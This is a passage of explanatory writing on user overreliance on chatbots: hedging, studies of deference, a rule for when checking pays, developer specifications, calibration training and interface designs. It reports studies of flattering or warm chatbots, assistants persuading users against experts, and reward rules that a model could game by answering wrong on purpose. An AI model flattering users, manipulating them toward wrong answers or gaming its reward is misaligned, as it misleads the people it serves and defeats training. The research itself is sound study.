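People also interpret a phrase in light of what they already expect from the speaker. In a second set of trivia games in *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people two agents that both used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's…". Otherwise, one agent sounded certain and the other doubtful. The same participants relied on the moderate phrases about 5 points more often when they came from the doubtful agent. "I'm pretty sure" expresses more confidence than people expect from an agent that is usually doubtful, and less than they expect from one that is usually certain.

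Trust also depended on the subject of the question. In another game, participants relied on moderately confident phrases 58.5% of the time in mathematics and 49.6% of the time in law. The researchers suggest that people still think of computers as calculators. If so, they are judging chatbots by the reliability of calculators, which work quite differently.

Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem much warmer and slightly more competent, but raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on systems they perceive as more competent, but that figure compares participants who formed different impressions of the same agent. The researchers did not assign those impressions at random, so the figure doesn't show that a greeting could raise reliance by that much. Studies of warmth that measure how often people accept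 false answers are better evidence of the danger.

Fluency, or how easy a text is to read and take in, can also affect belief. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. They were somewhat more likely to judge the easily readable statements true. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly long words made a text harder to process and its author seem less intelligent. A chatbot's clear, simple sentences may therefore be more persuasive than jargon, though neither study involved chatbots.

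In a 2025 experiment with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied whether a chatbot was friendly and whether it adapted its replies to agree with the user's opinions. Agreement made a more neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust in it, but made a friendly one seem less authentic and reduced trust. Users seem to notice flattery when a chatbot overdoes it, which suggests that they may find it harder to guard against a reserved chatbot that agrees with them.

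### A preference for answers without doubt

People may not like a chatbot that hedges, even if the hedges help them avoid mistakes. In the *REL-A.I.* game with two agents, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate each agent's competence out of 5. The agent that often expressed doubt scored 2.45, and the one that often expressed certainty scored 3.35. Only 39.8% of participants wanted to work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. Participants never saw the agents' answers, so this preference, like the one for the overconfident financial adviser, can't have come from better results.

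When chatbots are trained on human ratings, such preferences can affect how they write. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues tested an openly available reward model, a program that learns from such ratings to score replies during training. They had it score the opening words of answers to questions about capitals. Plain statements averaged 4.03, explicitly confident phrases 0.82 and hedged phrases −1.86. Training a chatbot to score well on this model would discourage hedging, but it would not encourage phrases such as "I'm absolutely certain" over plain statements.

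The human ratings behind the program show a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters may also have had good reasons for some of these choices, since a model's hedged replies may be wrong more often than its plain ones. The test of the reward model is better evidence of a bias against doubt, because it compared different ways to open a reply to the same questions, without including any answers that could be right or wrong.

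## Testing how often users follow wrong answers

People who prefer a confident-sounding chatbot might still catch its mistakes when they have to act on its answers. To test this, researchers mix wrong answers with right ones and count how often participants follow each kind.

Studies of older machines suggest that people can trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, or miss a real fault because no warning sounded. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to account for their accuracy. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it,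 even when the model had been more accurate. Neither tendency is universal, so studies of chatbots have to test for both.

### How to measure deference

An experiment needs two rates and the difference between them:

*R* = right answers the user follows / right answers the chatbot gives

*W* = wrong answers the user follows / wrong answers the chatbot gives

difference = *R* − *W*

*W* measures overreliance, and 1 − *R* measures underreliance. The difference *R* − *W* measures how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones, but different levels of overreliance and underreliance can produce the same difference.

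| User | Follows right answers | Follows wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Checks every answer in a perfect source | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Someone who defers to the chatbot will follow its right and wrong answers at similarly high rates. Someone who weighs every answer carefully but judges badly could show the same pattern, so it is evidence of deference but doesn't prove it.

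Agreement with a wrong answer also doesn't mean the chatbot caused the mistake. Kim and colleagues' questions had wrong answers that were tempting even without a chatbot, and the difference was −11 points among people who saw only the AI's answers. To measure the chatbot's influence, a researcher can include a group without a chatbot, or ask people for an answer before they see the chatbot's and count how many change it.

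Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for behaviour that might explain the rates. They planted errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip, and they logged every click, scroll and paste. People who accepted more errors tended to copy whole passages and keep going back to the chatbot's reply. Those who accepted fewer tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Some participants doubted an error, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it. These patterns are correlations, so a habit such as pasting whole passages may result from haste or low interest rather than cause mistakes.

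### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The best-known question in the original test is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

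In an experiment with 359 people, Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of 12.9 points, so they had some ability to spot mistakes, but not much. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives only the rate for wrong answers, rounded to 80%, and a reader can't tell from that alone whether people had any ability to spot mistakes.

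The result is more troubling than it would be for drug doses, because participants can check answers to this kind of question with simple arithmetic. But people often get such questions wrong even without a chatbot, so some participants may have agreed with a mistake they would have made anyway. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who consulted the erring chatbot became less accurate and more confident, according to a summary in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The summary adds that the pattern persisted when people were paid for right answers and when they were under time pressure.

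"Surrender" is still an interpretation, because its definition refers to minimal scrutiny, and the rate at which users follow wrong answers does not measure scrutiny. Someone who read a wrong explanation closely and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments require participants to answer every question, even when they are unsure and declining would be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model Step 3.5 Flash answered the questions incorrectly almost every time.

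In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, counting blank and nonsense replies, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does above search results. When no money was at stake, the rate fell from 35% without the advice to 1% with it.

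The third of the later experiments that used stored answers shows what participants gave in place of the missing "I don't know" answers. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, assuming both are shares of all six questions.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
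|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

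Money made people consult the AI somewhat less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and raised their accuracy when the AI was available. It also raised the share who declined by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect. The gap between the two groups stayed at 30 points or more. By the rounded figures in the table, people with access to the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

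### Who checks

In many experiments, participants cannot look things up, or researchers rely on them to report whether they did. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants install a browser extension that logged which pages they visited while they answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a button that opened a web search and an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answers were right half the time.

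Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. In Warren and colleagues' survey, by contrast, nearly everyone said they verified answers sometimes but not always. In the 199-person study, about 90% of the variation that the statistical model left unexplained was between people, and almost none was between questions. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other websites, but the study measured trust after the task, when experience with this chatbot could have affected it. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened came from links the chatbot supplied.

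Every question in this experiment carried the same 10p reward, and the wrong answers were chosen to be plausible, so participants had little reason to check some answers and not others. The results therefore don't show that people check out of habit, whatever the question. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants did respond when the stakes changed, which suggests that the same person might check an answer about a dose but not one about a film.

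More surprisingly, opening ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. This is probably largely because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer to each question. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many pages wrongly name elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer, "Asian elephants", could easily have found a page that made the same mistake.

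People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but this advantage was clear only when the chatbot had been right. The other tools may often have confirmed the chatbot's correct answers without revealing its mistakes.

Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly closing remarks to the same content. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with any answer, rather than making errors in particular harder to detect. That would still be harmful when the answer is wrong.

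### An assistant that argues against experts

A chatbot's answer may conflict with a doctor's or an engineer's. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide on a budget for a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Participants voted after reading an assessment in which experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and voted again.

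Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget now rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it. Some versions were warm, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, but neither feature detectably affected the votes. The plain, neutral version lowered people's confidence in the experts the most.

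The experiment doesn't quite establish the researchers' inference that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The assistant spoke last, and the experts couldn't reply. No participants heard the same arguments from a person or read them without a named author, so the arguments may have changed votes regardless of who made them. The scenario also had no right answer, so the changed votes show influence but can't count as overreliance. Participants who reconsidered after hearing objections may have been doing what careful voters should do.

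Even so, the result should worry anyone who expects an expert's opinion to protect people from a bad chatbot answer. One short conversation with an ordinary assistant reversed most of the approvals. A chatbot could argue just as fluently for 500 mg of labetalol to a patient whose doctor prescribed 100 mg, and the question of which dose to take does have a right answer.

### Whether deference is reasonable

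These experiments may make sensible people look foolish. If chatbots are usually right, following them is a good policy, and researchers who plant errors test people only in the minority of cases where it fails. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that their design avoids the problem because their AI was nearly always wrong, so nobody could have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

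That reply is mistaken, because a policy can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. Participants did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong. With 10 cents to gain or lose, following it was the best bet for anyone who thought it more than 50% likely to be right, and that was not a silly thing to think. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Similarly, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne planned to test checking with questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but current chatbots could answer most of them, so they had to write new questions.

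Shaw and Nave's two rates allow a rough test of the objection. Suppose people followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones whatever the chatbot's accuracy *r*, and found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong one. Their own accuracy would be

0.927*r* + 0.202(1 − *r*)

Accepting every answer gives an accuracy of *r*, which is higher than the accuracy from using judgement whenever *r* is above about 73%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would score about 85% by using their judgement and 90% by accepting every answer. The calculation also overstates how well people do by using their judgement, since rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee finding the right one. Users who detect errors this poorly and have no way to check answers do better by accepting everything a good chatbot tells them than by choosing which answers to accept.

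The objection is weaker when people know that their chatbot is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. They learned the correct answer after each conversation. In one group, the model was wrong in all of the first four conversations, but it still persuaded 61% of the students to adopt its answer to the fifth question.

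Some of them would have switched anyway, because they felt very unsure about the fifth question. The researchers put the average rate of switching by chance at 40%. Past experience might justify some of the other switches. Someone who had already seen a chatbot get nine out of ten answers right, and then saw four errors, would have seen it get nine of 14 right, or 64%, and could reasonably keep following it. But when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow their adviser in a real situation, this group gave an average of 2.5 out of 7, so many had apparently relied on a system they didn't trust.

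The students reasonably gave more weight to a model with a perfect record, which persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question after being right on the first four. They did not seem to judge the answer itself any better, though, and could not tell good arguments from bad ones. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 82% when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

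Participants also needed to be told the correct answers. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who got this feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. Ordinary users mostly get no feedback. For example, a patient who takes somewhat too much of a drug on a chatbot's advice and feels fine doesn't find out that the advice was wrong.

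So the objection shows that a high rate of following errors isn't irrational in itself, but not that people defer because they have worked out that it is worthwhile. If they had, they would stop when the chatbot's record turned bad, and they wouldn't need a bonus to look harder at an answer. A good average record is also a weak justification for deferring on rare facts and minor details, where errors cluster, and a user can sometimes tell that her question is of that kind.

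### Rejecting right answers

Underreliance gets fewer headlines than overreliance, partly because people who dismiss a correct answer rarely find out that it was correct. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones. Because a good chatbot gives many more right answers than wrong ones, even a low rejection rate can produce many errors. If the same rates applied to 1,000 answers from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would accept 80 wrong answers and reject 66 right ones. Above an accuracy of about 92%, the rejected right answers would outnumber the accepted wrong ones.

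The rates will probably change as chatbots improve. People can also reject right answers far more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants resisted even a consistently helpful adviser 62% of the time.

In *The Decision to Verify*, people who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This helped when the answer was wrong, but it hurt more when the answer was right, so these people were slightly less accurate overall, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. With a better chatbot, their doubts would presumably have reduced their accuracy more. However, the survey asked about difficulty only after each question, so some people may have called a question hard for the chatbot because they had just rejected its answer.

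High trust also went with better results when the chatbot was right and worse results when it was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots and related terms looked more useful because it predicted better answers when the chatbot was wrong and no clear loss when it was right. But in the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated themselves more familiar with AI were more likely to go along with the assistant, so people who know the terms may still not know when to object.

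A general warning to trust chatbots less would therefore help some people and harm others. The 63 participants who never opened an ordinary web page might benefit. Many of the 82 who always opened one did not need the warning, and some of them said they generally preferred search results to the chatbot.

### When checking pays

Nobody can check everything, and nobody should. A simple rule says when a check is worth the trouble:

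check if *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. The table applies the rule to questions about the turtle in *Momo* and the starting dose of labetalol. The chances and losses are invented, and time is valued at $15 an hour.

| | Colour of the turtle | Starting dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 20% | 2% |
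| Loss if wrong, *L* | $0.50 (mild embarrassment) | $5,000 (a fall and a hospital visit) |
| Expected loss, *p* × *L* | $0.10 | $100 |
| Cost of checking, *c* | $0.50 (two minutes) | $0.75 (three minutes with the leaflet) |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The chatbot is ten times as likely to be wrong about the turtle as about the dose, but only the dose is worth checking. Dividing *c* by *L* gives the chance of error above which checking is worthwhile. For the turtle it is 100%, so a check could never do better than break even. For the dose it is 0.015%, or about one error in 6,700 answers. No published test comes near to showing that a chatbot is that reliable, so the reader can tell that she should open the leaflet without knowing the chatbot's exact error rate. She usually has a better idea of how bad a mistake would be than of how likely it is, and that is often enough to decide whether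 to check.

The rule also applies to some of the experiments. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne paid participants £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each right answer. The hourly rate alone earned them 10p every 29 seconds. Since half the chatbot's answers were wrong, even a check that always found the right answer would have been worth only about 14 seconds of their time on average. For anyone who cared only about the money, never checking was close to the best policy. The time needed to check doesn't excuse Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, because they could have avoided a 10-cent loss by typing "I don't know", which takes no time.

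The rule assumes that the reader would otherwise act on the answer, that she can express the loss and her time in the same units, and that she cares only about the average result. Someone who especially wants to avoid a rare disaster should check more often than the rule requires. The rule also leaves out what she can learn about the chatbot from a check and use next time, which is another reason to check a little more. Most importantly, it assumes a perfect check, one that exposes every error in time to avoid the loss and never makes her doubt a right answer.

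Real checks are less reliable. Let *d* be the share of errors that a check catches, *f* the chance that it wrongly turns the reader against a right answer, and *U* the loss from rejecting a right answer. Checking then pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *U* > *c*

The official leaflet has a *d* close to 1 and an *f* close to 0 for checking a starting dose. A second chatbot trained on similar text may have a much lower *d*. A quick web search on the mirror question probably had a low *d* and a fairly high *f*, since a page about elephants would support the wrong answer and cast doubt on the right one. The reader who wants to combine labetalol with two other medicines cannot rely on the leaflet alone. A 20-minute call to a pharmacist would cost her $5 of time. With the same $5,000 at risk, the call would be worth making if the chance of error were above 0.1%, assuming the pharmacist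 catches the mistake.

Someone who doubts an answer can also reject it without checking, for an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *U*. Suppose the reader distrusts the 100 mg figure and leaves her blood pressure untreated for some weeks, at a loss equivalent to $200. If there is a 98% chance that the figure was right, her expected loss from rejecting it is $196. In this example, that is almost twice the expected loss from accepting it unchecked, and either loss is far more than the three minutes needed to check the leaflet are worth.

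## Building an assistant whose tone matches its reliability

A reader may look up her labetalol dose without being told to, because a mistake would be serious. For her many other questions, she could more easily choose which answers to check if the doubtful ones sounded doubtful. A developer who wants this has to decide what the assistant should say when it may be wrong, train it to say that, and design what appears around the answer on the screen. The developer then has to test whether people use right answers and reject wrong ones more often than before.

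### What developers ask their models to say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. A warning matters more when the model is less certain and when a wrong answer could cause more harm. The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By default, models should express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only when asked.

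The examples in the Spec rule out needless doubt as well as false certainty. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash (a long code calculated from a piece of text) of "gremlin". The model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate the hash. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" breaks the rules, and giving one without a hedge is worse. But replying to a difficult maths problem with "This question is too hard for me" also breaks the rules.

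OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It warns against unnecessary caveats and against poor answers to medical questions caused by excessive caution.

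OpenAI's rule depends partly on the consequences for the user, while Anthropic's depends mainly on the model's confidence. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about both a film and a drug dose. Under OpenAI's rule, it could leave the doubt out of the film answer but should probably mention it with the dose. Read strictly, Anthropic's rule would have both answers sound 95% sure. Leaving out a hedge can make an answer seem certain, since participants in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain statements almost as often as on explicit claims of certainty. But the words "when relevant" give Claude some room to skip trivial doubts, so the two rules may lead to similar replies in practice.

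OpenAI's ranking puts the outcomes in order but doesn't show how much better each one is than the next, so it can't determine when to hedge. Invented values can supply those differences.

| | Film question | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −20 |

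If the answer has probability *p* of being right, a confident reply to the film question has a higher expected value than a hedged one when

*p* × (1 − 0.8) > (1 − *p*) × (2 − 0.5)

For the film question, a plain answer beats a hedged one when *p*, the chance of being right, is above about 88%, and a hedged answer beats no answer when *p* is above about 38%. For the dose, the two thresholds rise to about 99% and 86%. With a 95% chance of being right, the model should therefore answer the film question plainly and hedge the dose. The values in both columns follow OpenAI's order, but they lead to different wording for the same degree of doubt.

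These documents describe goals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. The rule on uncertainty is also a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's levels of authority, so a company building a product on an OpenAI model can ask for a different style.

Developers also change tone in response to user feedback. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it cut unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing for this reason. The change could make tone match reliability better or worse, depending on which answers lost their caveats. The announcement includes no figures on this.

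### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore scores as much as knowledge, as it does on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it does nothing to discourage confident mistakes.

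Damani and colleagues at MIT changed the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness. The second subtracts the Brier score for that one answer.

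Suppose the model gives a dose with 90% confidence. If the dose is right, the reward is 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99. If it is wrong, the reward is 0 − 0.9² = −0.81. Lowering the confidence to 50% would reduce the reward for a right dose to 0.75 and the penalty for a wrong one to 0.25.

To find the best confidence to state, let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*²

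which simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40. The remaining *p*² grows with the chance of being right, so choosing the answer most likely to be correct also raises the average score.

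Other scoring rules that reward accurate confidence can, when combined with a reward for correctness, give a model a higher score for deliberately answering wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. Under this penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model states its confidence as exactly 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

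The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and with the weights in RLCR the best expected reward is never below 0. If the penalty counted double, deliberate errors would again have a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever that answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allowed this trick but did not show models using it on practical data. The danger may therefore be more theoretical than real, but there is little downside to choosing a reward that avoids it.

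Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, on questions like those used in training and on other kinds. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also did better than separate programs trained to judge a model's confidence after it had answered.

Training can improve a model's calibration on unfamiliar questions and still leave it poor. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, trained with a reward based only on the Brier score. On trivia questions like those in its training, its expected calibration error was about 0.16 and its AUROC about 0.83. On school maths problems, which it had not been trained on, the error was about 0.33 and the AUROC about 0.67. These results are consistent with those of Damani and colleagues, who compared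 RLCR with ordinary training, not with perfect calibration. A developer who trains a model's confidence on trivia should therefore test it on questions about medicines before showing that confidence to patients.

Researchers disagree about how much such training can achieve. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training left accuracy intact and turned most of the remaining errors into low-confidence ones. The researchers think the model already had information about its likely errors and learned to express it more selectively. Yona and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think some errors produce no usable signal inside the model. They cite work in which models learned to "confess" to intentional violations of safety rules, but the training did not carry over to factual errors. Both views could be partly right, because training can teach a model to report uncertainty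 only where the model has internal information about a likely error.

More recent methods mostly change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness reward and Brier penalty but has the model give its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training a model to write its confidence as text has drawbacks, and proposes a separate readout instead. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes an approach that attaches a confidence score to each sentence. That would suit a reply about labetalol in which the starting dose is well established but the advice about combining it with other drugs is not.

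All of these methods produce numbers, but OpenAI wants its models to use words by default, so someone has to match the words to the numbers. The Spec lists "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" together as suitable when the model has a leading guess that could well be wrong, but people may not treat them as equivalent. In the first trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, the small group of participants relied on answers with "I believe it's" more often than on answers with "I think it's". A developer should therefore test how users understand a phrase before assigning it to a level of confidence.

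### Why hedging every answer fails

If a developer skipped the training and put "I may be wrong" in front of every answer, the warning would always be true, but it wouldn't help users choose which answers to check because it would be the same on all of them.

Suppose instead that a chatbot gets 90 answers in 100 right, and hedges 8 of the 10 wrong answers but only 9 of the 90 right ones. Then 9 of the 17 hedged answers are right (53%), as are 81 of the 83 unhedged ones (98%). The user can find 8 of the 10 mistakes by checking only the 17 hedged answers. This would be a good result for current methods, because these hedges, treated as a signal with two levels, have an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range in the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed.

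Yona and colleagues want a model's hedges to reflect its uncertainty about each answer. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would count as a hypothesis. They compare this to the way patients trust a doctor who distinguishes a diagnosis from a guess, even though the doctor doesn't know everything.

The proposal's advantage is that a model can still give doubtful answers, many of which are right. But the new definition doesn't change what happens to a patient who acts on a hedged but wrong answer of 500 mg. The hedge makes the error less harmful only if she reads it and can check the dose elsewhere. The definition could also reward developers for adding hedges, unless they also count how many right answers are hedged.

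Sometimes the model can look up the answer instead of reporting that it is unsure. Yona and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to search has to detect its own uncertainty, or it will search too often or too rarely. OpenAI's Spec encourages models to use tools to improve their confidence. In one of its examples, a model asked for the population of Paraguay looks up a recent estimate instead of repeating an old census figure. For the starting dose of labetalol, opening and linking to the official leaflet would help the reader much more than adding "I think".

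### What the interface can add

Even well-placed hedges help only if people act on them. Developers can also add warnings, buttons or delays around the answer, and researchers have tested several of these.

In an experiment with 477 people, Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made false health claims more credible. They also compared three additions to the chatbot with a version that had none. According to McVerry, one group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a second had to click a verification button before continuing, and a third could choose whether to click one. The button let them find out whether evidence supported the answer.

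The warning icon alone did not offset the effect of the conversational style. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a verification button. OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, so the finding about style concerns a choice developers are making. The experiment doesn't show how much that change affected belief.

The result for clicking is harder to interpret because people who clicked by choice may have been more sceptical to begin with. A fall in trust among those who had to click would be stronger evidence that verification works, but McVerry doesn't give their results separately. The experiment also used only false answers, so a button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones.

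The icon's failure resembles the weak effect of the confidence labels that Warren and colleagues tested, but general warnings may sometimes work. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier controlled study in which simple, persistent disclaimers were effective. The wording, position and task may all affect whether a warning works.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, an interface that gives users far more detail than a warning. It splits a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. Users can see which claims in the answer have support and which have none. They can also see which claims in the papers the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't show.

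In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA worked with four papers about Mars exploration. One task was to edit a chatbot's 300-word summary of the papers, and the other was to edit its defence of one paper against criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
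| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on its draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The falls in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. Participants trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface in limited time may have left people with less attention for editing. They also suggest that the detailed evidence may have made the whole system seem more trustworthy, even as it lowered trust in the model.

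The way they measured reliance allows another explanation. They counted how many words a participant would have to add, remove or replace to turn the draft into the final text, ignoring small words such as "the", and calculated

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer text)

A score of 1 means the participant left the draft alone. But someone who checked every claim and found them all correct would also score 1, and someone who changed "100" to "500" would score almost 1. The score measures the amount of editing, whether or not the edits corrected anything. PaperTrail might have helped people find the few claims that needed fixing, or it might have had no effect on their work.

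With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in reliance. The researchers excluded another 12 who finished it because they rushed, entered gibberish or experienced system delays. The result is still a useful warning to designers that lower trust ratings don't guarantee that people will use fewer wrong answers.

An older approach tries to change users' behaviour directly. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to lower its carbohydrate content, with help from a simulated AI. In one design, they made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for its suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

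These designs reduced overreliance more than an explanation alone did, although people still followed some wrong advice. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so they could be least effective for people who might need the most help.

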